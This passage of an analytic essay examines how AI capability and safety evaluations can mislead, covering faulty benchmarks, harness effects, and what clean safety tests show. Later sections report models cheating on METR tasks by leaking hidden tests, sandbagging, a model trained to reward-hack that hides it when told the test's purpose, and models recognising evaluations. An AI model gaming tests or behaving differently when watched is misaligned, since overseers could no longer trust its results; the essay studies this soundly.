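Performance can also make a model look more competent than it is. Kalaitzidis (*The Evaluation Trap*, 2026) argues that most benchmarks can't distinguish a system that has the claimed ability from one that reaches the same answers in another way. He wants researchers to work out what the ability requires before they write the test, then reject any test that a system without it could pass. For the legal benchmark, testers might take a well-known case and change one fact so that the usual answer becomes wrong. A model that relies on memory should then fail more often than one that applies the rule. His advice is harder to follow for an ability like "legal reasoning", because experts may not agree on what it requires,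 even in lawyers.

*Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that evaluators who report an average already rely on a theory of capability, classical test theory. It treats an observed score as a true score plus random error and gives every question the same weight. Item response theory instead uses the specific questions a test-taker got right to estimate an underlying ability. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is σ(aθ − b), where θ is the ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ converts the result to a probability. Two models that each score 90% can get different ability estimates if they missed different questions.

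Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a list of skills that a test-taker either has or lacks. Suppose half the questions on a legal test require applying a rule to the facts, and the other half also require recognising which case is binding. Model A can apply rules but can't recognise binding cases. It gets 95% of the easier half right and 25% of the harder half by guessing, which makes 60% overall. Model B has both skills but slips on 40% of all questions, so it also scores 60%. The difference matters to a law firm because repeated attempts might catch many of B's slips but wouldn't give A the skill it lacks. The diagnosis depends on someone having correctly identified which skills each question needs.

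These theories, which psychologists developed for people, assume that errors are random. Language models often make systematic errors that depend on the wording of a question or the settings of the test. Averaging over many natural wordings might cancel out some of these errors, but most benchmarks contain only one wording of each question. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state which theory they used and what it assumes, so that readers can object to it. They don't claim that any one theory is correct.

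Freiesleben thinks a claim about something like reasoning needs more than a list of assumptions, because the word itself needs a meaning. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), he argues for a return to Cronbach and Meehl's networks. He thinks researchers can give "reasoning" a definite meaning by stating how it relates to other capabilities and to test results, without deciding whether models really contain such a thing. The developer of the legal benchmark would have to predict how legal reasoning relates to, for instance, reading comprehension and spotting bad arguments, and then test those predictions on models.

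The available evidence suggests that the relationships between test scores in one generation of models may not hold in the next. Reynolds cites an analysis of 591 models on 12 tests, in which models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. But David Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks found that a single common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, and only 64% once there were models that reason at length before answering. A high mathematics score may therefore have been better evidence of general ability in 2023 than it is now.

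### From the benchmark to the law firm

Reynolds traces the gap between the legal score and legal research to a puzzle about induction by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green. Goodman defined "grue" to cover green things examined before a certain date and blue things not examined before then. The emeralds examined before that date therefore fit "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally well, but the two claims imply different colors for emeralds first examined later. Goodman called a predicate projectible if observed cases support extending it to unobserved ones.

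The 90% score likewise fits both "good at legal research" and "good at legal questions when someone supplies the law". Goodman preferred predicates that people had often projected successfully, which may help explain why the broader reading is so tempting. People who can answer difficult legal questions can usually also look up a case, but the inference has earned its good record only with people. Instead of relying on past success, Reynolds asks evaluators to state exactly what they are extending the result to and which differences could make that extension fail.

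Decisions often combine several studies, and the conclusion can be wrong even when every study is sound. Suppose the developer's 90% benchmark score is accurate, and another study shows that lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for cases. Suppose also that the product overlooks a binding case in 20% of requests. One reviewed memo in five could then have a serious defect even though both figures are correct, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the lawyers checked only the citations in the drafts.

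According to Reynolds, vendors advertised commercial legal-research tools as free of hallucinations on the grounds that the tools search authoritative databases. Researchers later tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Combining the studies can mislead in a subtler way even when they cover the same systems and requests. Suppose system A scores higher on the benchmark than system B and produces 10 defective drafts per 100 requests, against B's 40. Lawyers catch 45 of these 50 defects, or 90%. Applying that rate to A suggests that only one defect per 100 will remain. But suppose B's defects are all invented citations, which the lawyers always catch, while half of A's are missing cases, which they never notice. Then A's final memos contain five defects per 100 and B's contain none. Both studies were right, but the firm got a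 worse result by choosing the system with the higher score. It could have safely combined the studies only if the lawyers' success rate, for a given draft outcome, didn't depend on the system's score.

Reynolds's general principle is that good support for each of two inferences doesn't amount to good support for the inference that joins them. Reynolds accepts that Kane had already covered this by requiring an argument to be complete, and presents the contribution as a practical check. Before joining two studies, the evaluator compares the system, cases, conditions, outcome and period in each, and looks for anything that might make the second result depend on the first. This seems most useful when developers run one study and buyers run the other, because neither sees the whole argument.

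### Is prediction enough?

Machine learning has a long tradition of avoiding most of these questions. In the late 1980s, after years of grand promises about AI, the US defence research agency DARPA began to judge projects on concrete problems, with public training data and a hidden test set. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how this became the field's standard method and then spread to other sciences. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, proved itself on a benchmark of this kind, and its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Researchers could see that its predictions were better than its rivals' without a theory of what it means to understand proteins.

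One could reasonably argue that a benchmark for legal models only has to predict performance that people care about, and that a "capability" is just a convenient name for a pattern in the results. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar tasks. Its practical aim is to find the groups on which a model is weak and choose training data to improve its performance on them.

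Prediction seems to be enough for a narrow decision. Reynolds describes an invented study by an Ontario employment-law firm that is considering an AI research assistant. The firm takes 200 past requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employee is due. Two lawyers list the binding authorities for each request before they see the assistant's work. The firm will accept a defect rate of up to 3% after its lawyers review the memos. On termination clauses, one memo in 200 has a defect, which puts the upper confidence limit on the defect rate at 2.35%, so the assistant passes. On notice periods, 18 of the 200 memos have defects, so it fails.

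The firm can now use the assistant for termination clauses without deciding whether the model can reason about law. It also no longer needs the developer's benchmark, except perhaps to choose which products to test. The study doesn't show that the benchmark predicts defects. The firm tested one product, whose benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests, so the score can't explain why some memos had defects and others didn't. To test the benchmark, someone would have to run several products on the same requests.

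Even this narrow result depends on the test conditions. When the firm repeats the termination-clause requests with irrelevant cases added near the top of the search results, two memos have defects. The upper limit rises to 3.11%, and the firm can't say whether the assistant meets its standard in those conditions. An average that hardly changes can also hide larger changes on individual questions. Reynolds reports on a real dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The typical average score changed by less than one percentage point because gains and losses cancelled out, but scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average. A firm that depends on particular kinds of question would want to know which ones got worse.

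Prediction is a weaker standard when nobody can observe the outcome in time. The Ontario firm has hundreds of closed files to check against, but a developer who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon has no such record and must reason from tests to a situation that nobody has sampled. A claim that a model is generally capable has the same difficulty, because it covers tasks that no one has thought of yet. Kalaitzidis adds that developers who optimise for a benchmark may produce models that do well only under its conditions. He says he would be proved wrong by evidence that ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions as well as tests designed around mechanisms do. His worked example is an audit of a single research proposal, so it can't settle that question.

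A theory of capability seems worth having only if it improves predictions, as a defender of prediction could argue, but we still need judgement about which cases are alike. Finding a "stable pattern across similar tasks" requires deciding which tasks are similar, and Goodman's puzzle shows that past results alone can't settle that. For the termination clauses, ordinary legal knowledge is enough to say that next month's requests will resemble last month's. It takes much more to say that legal research resembles answering questions from supplied text, and human experience is an uncertain guide to whether the two tasks are alike for a language model.

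The firm will face the same problem when the vendor updates the model. It can reuse its requests, lists of authorities and scoring rules, but it has no results for the new version, even if the product has the same name and a higher benchmark score. It will have to run the requests again unless someone has shown that higher scores on that benchmark correlate with fewer defects in work like its own.

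## Why are capability scores revised after publication?

A published score can change while the model stays the same, because no test measures a model by itself. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem similarly argued in 1906 that physicists derive predictions from a hypothesis together with many other assumptions, such as how their instruments work, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of these is false. In the 1840s, for example, Uranus kept straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers could blame the laws or their assumption that they knew every planet pulling on Uranus, and the observations fitted either explanation.

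An evaluation can't test a model's ability separately from the assumptions behind the test, which is an instance of the Duhem problem. A developer who expects a model to repair a bug also assumes that the task describes the bug properly, that the grader accepts any correct repair, and that the harness doesn't interfere. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or one of those assumptions may be false. A surprising success is also ambiguous, since the grader may have accepted a bad repair or the model may have seen the answer during training. When testers revise a published score, it is usually because they now attribute some failures or successes to a false assumption rather than to the model's ability.

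### Faulty tasks

For about eighteen months, developers used SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of coding ability. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem in open-source software. The model receives the problem report and the code, and it passes if its fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers screened 1,699 candidate tasks for faults. By early 2026 the best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

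OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

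The benchmark has 82 faulty tasks, about 16% of the total. They matter more as models improve because they can make up a larger share of the remaining failures. If a model failed all 82, they would account for 27% of its failures at a score of 40% and 86% at a score of 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled it in its chain of thought (its written reasoning) from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. Earlier models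 may have passed some of the same tasks, so memory may not explain the whole gain. But OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

The recommendation lasted about five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents examined these, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Engineers put the number at 249 in a separate review. Some faults made the benchmark too easy because the tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

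The best pass rate on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so at least 56 passes must have come from broken tasks. Lax tests or leaked answers could explain some of these. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

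Benchmarks written from scratch by experts have had similar trouble. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, which originally estimated that 7% of them contained errors. A second review of a random sample found errors in about 5%. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected release of 12 June, put the figure at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

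Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier. If every error had caused the grader to reject the right answer, a mathematician who solved every problem would have scored 62%. The errors also cast doubt on Epoch's earlier estimate that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of FrontierMath. Epoch made that estimate when it still put the error rate at 7%, and some of the problems that seemed too hard for the models may have had wrong answers in the key.

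Researchers still find errors in old benchmarks. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a 1 December study of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that developers have used for years. Two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models from three companies. They examined 69 disputed questions and found that the answer key was wrong on 63. The wrong answers affect only 1.2% of the questions, too few to change a comparison between a weak model and a strong one, but enough to decide the order of two models that both score above 90%.

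### When a model cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. To calculate a time horizon, METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A 50% horizon of ten hours therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours, not that the model works for ten hours.

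Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

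| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement of what Sol can do. A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the run as either a success or a failure requires an assumption. Discarding the run avoids this, but Sol cheated on several of the longest tasks, and without them METR had little data for estimating where the curve should cross 50%. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour estimate is also far above the range in which METR trusts its tasks to provide reliable measurements.

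Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots, which would make anyone doubt the scale. The cheating is still a finding about the model's propensities, though METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often it happens. To estimate capability, METR used the long-term trend in AI progress and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It concluded that the model, Sol, was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, and that it couldn't fully automate AI research. That conclusion is more stable than any of the three numbers, but it depends partly on results that METR didn't produce.

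### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games in which players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games, but in May 2026 the best models still scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, read 160 recorded games to find out why. Models could identify what individual actions did but failed to combine these observations into an understanding of how the game worked, and they often misidentified an unfamiliar game as Tetris or Breakout.

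In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

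The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off, 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

The 62.7% score, from the Standard harness, is the fairer basis for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since they are all tested under the same conditions. The 99.9% score is better evidence of what Astra can do at its best, and probably of what a customer gets from a product that includes OpenAI's memory features. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score and claimed that the model "saturates" the benchmark. Many reports then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from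 a harness, not the model* admits that the site had made this comparison itself. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result and labels them.

The result also complicates the diagnosis from May, because poor memory might explain some of the earlier models' failures to combine observations. The recorded games are still direct evidence that those models reasoned badly, and better memory wouldn't obviously stop a model from mistaking a game for Breakout. Running the earlier models with their own providers' memory features would help separate the two causes.

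Differences of this kind also occur outside games. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch AI analysis in which changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The company hosting a model can also affect its score. GLM-4.6 got around 80% on a set of graduate-level science questions through some hosts and under 40% through others, partly because some of them cut its answers short.

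### Sudden abilities and collapsing puzzles

Sometimes the dispute is about how testers turned answers into a score, even though the tasks and the harness are fine. In 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which were absent in smaller language models and appeared in larger ones. On some arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew, then rose sharply. This worried people who wanted to predict what the next model could do.

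*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the metric. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 70% per digit, it gets 3% of the answers right, and at 90% it gets 35%. Steady improvement on digits therefore looks like a sudden jump in the test score. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement became much smoother. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on a large collection of tests appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit.

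This changed how people should explain the jumps, but the original scores were correct. Someone who uses a model for accounting needs every digit to be right, so for them the ability does arrive quite suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues also didn't claim that models never acquire abilities abruptly. Du and colleagues (2024) later found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their training error fell below a certain level, even with metrics that gave partial credit.

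A similar argument began in June 2025 over *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave puzzles to models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. As they approached that point, they also began to reason less, although they were well below their output limits. The researchers suggested that such models might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

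Critics attributed the models' failures to the test. The best-known reply, by Alex Lawsen, listed Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later described it as a joke that had got out of hand, but it contained two serious objections. First, the Apple team had asked the models to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, and listing them could exceed the models' output limit of about 64,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models write. Second, the team had included versions of a river-crossing puzzle that have no solution, with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, and had counted the models' answers as failures.

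The objection about the river puzzle is correct, and those results should be excluded. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves. The output limit also explains less than critics hoped. If a move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens, the limit shouldn't matter until around 13 disks, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always failed with eight, which takes 255 moves. Models also failed at about the same point when the Apple team gave them the procedure for solving the puzzle. Lawsen found that models could write a short program to solve the 15-disk version, but a program for such a famous puzzle may come from memory, and writing one is a different skill from carrying out the steps.

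So the Apple team found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, but overstated it at the largest puzzle sizes. Their broader suggestion of a fundamental barrier has held up less well. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, in games whose rules it had to discover. These games differ from Apple's puzzles, and the result doesn't change what Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do, but it is hard to reconcile with a barrier that applies to language models in general.

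### Corrections and excuses

Duhem thought that logic alone couldn't tell a scientist which assumption to give up, and that the decision took "good sense". Later observations can inform that decision, as they did in astronomy. Urbain Le Verrier explained the path of Uranus by proposing an unknown planet, and calculated where it should be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit by replacing Newton's theory of gravity.

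The best corrections to AI scores rest on evidence that holds regardless of whose model failed. Anyone can check that a problem report never mentions "get_annotation", and the missing name is a fault even if a company whose scores have stalled has a motive to blame the benchmark. The SWE-bench Pro audit is slightly weaker in this respect. Its engineers sensibly formed their own view of each task before reading the automated analysis, but they reviewed only flagged tasks, so nobody can tell how often they would have called an ordinary task broken.

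A fair audit also has to examine tasks that models passed. OpenAI chose its 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks because a model had often failed them, so the faults its engineers could find were mostly ones that had lowered scores. Dropping those tasks would raise nearly every model's score, while any lax tests among the other 362 would keep inflating the results. OpenAI partly made up for this by checking whether models had memorised the answers. The MMLU study has a similar limit if it selected disputed questions because models' answers differed from the key, since that method would miss questions where the models and the key share the same wrong answer.

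A good explanation should imply a prediction that could turn out false. For example, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems, which might explain a high score by an OpenAI model. If so, the model should do better on those problems than on the ones held back. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the opposite for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the problems OpenAI has access to and 50% of the held-back ones.

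Nobody seems to have run an equally clear test on a more recent dispute. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reports that private material now makes up 60% of the index and that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from fourth place to ninth. Its developers may have trained it for the public questions. The physicist Stephen Hsu offered another explanation, that Chinese companies haven't made mathematics and science a priority. If Hsu is right, the model should be weak in science on both public and private questions. If its developers trained it for the test, it should do worse on private questions than on public ones in every subject. The overall ranking can't show which explanation is right.

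Some revisions come with too little information for anyone to judge them. IT之家's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), a Chinese report based on an article in Fortune, says that OpenAI changed figures in its Astra announcement within hours of posting it. The changes lowered Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, from 4.2% to 2%, and also lowered some scores for Anthropic's models. OpenAI replied that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the harness and the run, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimates. That may be true, but a two-point change matters much more for an error rate of 4% than for a score of 80%.

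*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that rankings be published only with an audit trail. For coding benchmarks, this would include the results of any audit, the requirements that hidden tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks, if one exists. For Astra's hallucination rate, the audit trail would have to include the runs behind both figures and the reason for preferring the lower one.

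## What does a clean safety test show?

A safety test is clean when testers look for a dangerous ability or tendency and don't find it. Suppose they ask a model to break into a practice computer network. If it gets in, and they confirm that it didn't use a leaked answer, they know it can break into at least one network of that kind. If it doesn't get in, even after many attempts, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or a confusing prompt.

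Under Bayes' rule, a verified break-in is strong evidence that a model has the ability, even if the test misses most models that have it, because the false-alarm rate is close to zero. The strength of a clean result depends on the test's detection rate, the share of dangerous models it would catch. If the test would catch 99% of them, a clean result would lower a 5% probability that a model is dangerous to about 0.05%. But testers rarely know the detection rate, and it may be much lower than they hope.

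### Lower bounds and upper bounds

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. Their main reason is that nobody has a principled way to tell when testers have drawn out everything a model can do. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of memory error. With a better harness from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

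The example is from 2024, and Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might depend less on their harnesses, though they were very unsure. The gap hadn't closed by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points because of the harness. A model can also pick up missing skills from material it reads while it works, so it may complete a dangerous task in practice even if it failed at each part in testing.

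Clean results are also hard to extend to untested situations, and attackers aren't limited to the questions in a test. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk from its Mythos 5 model "very low". *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes unauthorised actions on the live internet that earlier testing hadn't predicted.

How much a clean test shows depends on who might cause the harm. To assess misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. A developer can help by giving testers a version without safety training and letting them retrain it. They lose that advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it. If the model might cause harm by acting on its own, testers have to draw out every ability it could use, and it might use some that no person managed to draw out.

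Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failed attempt doesn't prove inability. But a reader can still learn something from failures, and more if several skilled teams with different tools have all failed. How much more depends on the assumptions behind the test.

### What a safety claim has to assume

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out these assumptions. Developers usually begin by listing the ways a model could cause harm. They then design "proxy" tasks, which are safer or simpler stand-ins for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it fails, they treat it as safe in that respect. For an existing model, the inference needs three assumptions, which are easier to defend for misuse than for a model acting on its own:

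| Assumption | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every route to the harm | Possible to justify if they can find every route that attackers could, which is hard when the attacker is a state | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the proxy task can't do the harmful one | Possible to justify if testers understand the routes as well as attackers do | Unclear how, because the model may not need the skill that the proxy measures |
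| Testers have drawn out enough of the model's ability | Possible to justify if testers have better access than attackers | Unclear how, because testers would have to get close to the model's true limit |

A clean result is even weaker evidence about the next model. Developers look for precursors, milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the dangerous ability requires the precursor and the gap between them is long enough for developers to test in between. A single improvement in training could produce both at once, giving developers no warning.

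Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if the experts found them inadequate. They argue that nobody currently knows how to justify some of the assumptions for autonomous systems, so applying the rule to high-risk models would probably stop their development now. Even people who reject the rule can use the list of assumptions to ask specific questions about a clean result.

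### Tasks that are easier than the harm

Defenders of testing can reply that developers can rule out a harm without finding a model's exact limit, if the model fails a task that is clearly easier than causing the harm. A model that can't find a memory error in a 20-line program, even after testers point to the right line, almost certainly can't hack into a bank. This conclusion holds even if the testers' elicitation was imperfect, as long as better elicitation wouldn't close such a large gap. GPT-4 Turbo's 5% score wouldn't have met this standard, because the model had already exploited some of the errors.

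This reply works well when the gap between the task and the harm is large. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, but they say nobody can rigorously justify such predictions. Requiring a rigorous justification seems too demanding for an extreme case like the 20-line program. Their objection is stronger when the task and the harm are closer in difficulty, because people judge difficulty by what is hard for people. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that human experts would miss. Such a model might fail a test that experts find easy and still be dangerous.

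Developers also run out of easy tests as models improve, and then have to use tasks closer to the harm. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses a test from Anthropic's August 2026 report in which models diagnose research problems that the company's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. Model 2, an internal model, scored 62.8%, and the earlier Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. Model 2 still falls short of Anthropic's estimate, but a better harness has closed wider gaps on other tests.

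Anthropic also argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported this claim. The risk itself may still have been very low.

Rule-out tests can't show whether a model will do the harmful things it is capable of, because no easier task would reveal that. And failing one rules out a capability only if the model tried.

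### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and it can also sandbag because someone instructed it to. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains the risk that a model may change its behaviour to appear less dangerous when it recognises a test. For example, it might deliberately fail a hacking task, or resist a temptation that it would give in to elsewhere.

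A model can sandbag without bad motives. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports two reasons Anthropic gives for sandbagging. A model might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, which could lower its score on a test of deception. Or it might be misaligned and underperform to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. The scores could look the same in both cases.

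In the earlier example with a 5% prior, the test caught 70% of harmful models, and a clean result lowered the probability that a model was harmful to 1.6%. Now suppose that most harmful models recognise the test and behave well, which cuts the detection rate to 10%. Then 90 of the 100 harmful models pass, along with 1,805 of the 1,900 harmless ones, so the probability that a model is harmful after a clean result is 90/1,895, or about 4.7%.

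A failed test would also be weaker evidence, raising the probability that the model is harmful to only 9.5% instead of 42%. A developer who considers the two detection rates equally likely should use their average, 40%, which gives a probability of about 3.2% after a clean result. If harmful models were so careful during tests that they failed less often than harmless ones, a clean result would be slight evidence that the model was harmful.

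An experiment in Anthropic's August report, which Mowshowitz quotes, shows that the effect can occur mainly in the models that testers most want to catch. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to reward-hack, which means getting a high score by any available method instead of doing the task as intended. On a coding test, the trained model reward-hacked more than the original. When the researchers presented the test as a check for reward hacking, the trained model did it significantly less and often wrote that it was holding back to satisfy the evaluation. The new framing made no significant difference to the original model.

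The experiment was artificial, since the researchers created the tendency themselves and told the model what the test was for. But because the testers know the tendency is there, they can measure how often they detect it. A tendency that arose by accident might not be equally easy to find.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and reported large improvements on its alignment tests. The model was also much better than earlier models at recognising those tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, it showed that it recognised a test in about 13% of cases, either by saying so or by refusing to answer. For example, when an automated tester pressed it to agree with political views, the model replied that it thought this was a test and would prefer honesty about what was going on.

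The 13% includes only suspicion the model expressed openly, so Anthropic's researchers also looked for signs of recognition in its internal representations, which are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts. Some of these, including one for "fake or suspicious content", had grown stronger during training and were active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

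The researchers then suppressed these representations while the model ran. The model mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained some, but not all, of the model's improvement.

The experiment is better evidence than the 13% because the researchers changed something inside the model and observed the effect on its behaviour. It suggests that Sonnet 4.5's test results made it look somewhat better behaved than it is when it doesn't suspect a test. It doesn't show that the model was hiding bad intentions. Anthropic guesses that recognising a test brings the model's ethical principles to mind, much as people drive more carefully when they see a police car. Transformer also quotes Apollo Research, which tested the model independently and couldn't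 rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

It is also hard to suppress suspicion of tests without affecting anything else. A representation of "fake or suspicious content" may help a model recognise real fraud, so the model may have misbehaved more because it had become less suspicious in general. The suppression may also have been incomplete, in which case the model could behave worse with no awareness of being tested than it did in the experiment. The comparison with earlier models shows that Sonnet 4.5 had probably not got worse, but it doesn't show how well either generation behaves outside tests.

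Later research has found that models can recognize a test without saying so. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* reports signs of hidden evaluation awareness in 7.6% of interactions. This figure can't be compared with Sonnet 4.5's 13% because the methods were different. In later research, Anthropic acknowledges that selecting transcripts in which a model never mentions a test is far from enough to rule out subtler recognition.

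In its review of Anthropic's 2025 risk report on Claude Opus 4, METR raised the related worry that the model could in theory do significant misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without the evaluations making this obvious. METR still thought this unlikely, but it based that judgement on experience with earlier models and on Opus 4's limited abilities, which means that much of the reassurance came from prior beliefs rather than from the evaluation results.

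### Would models sabotage safety research?

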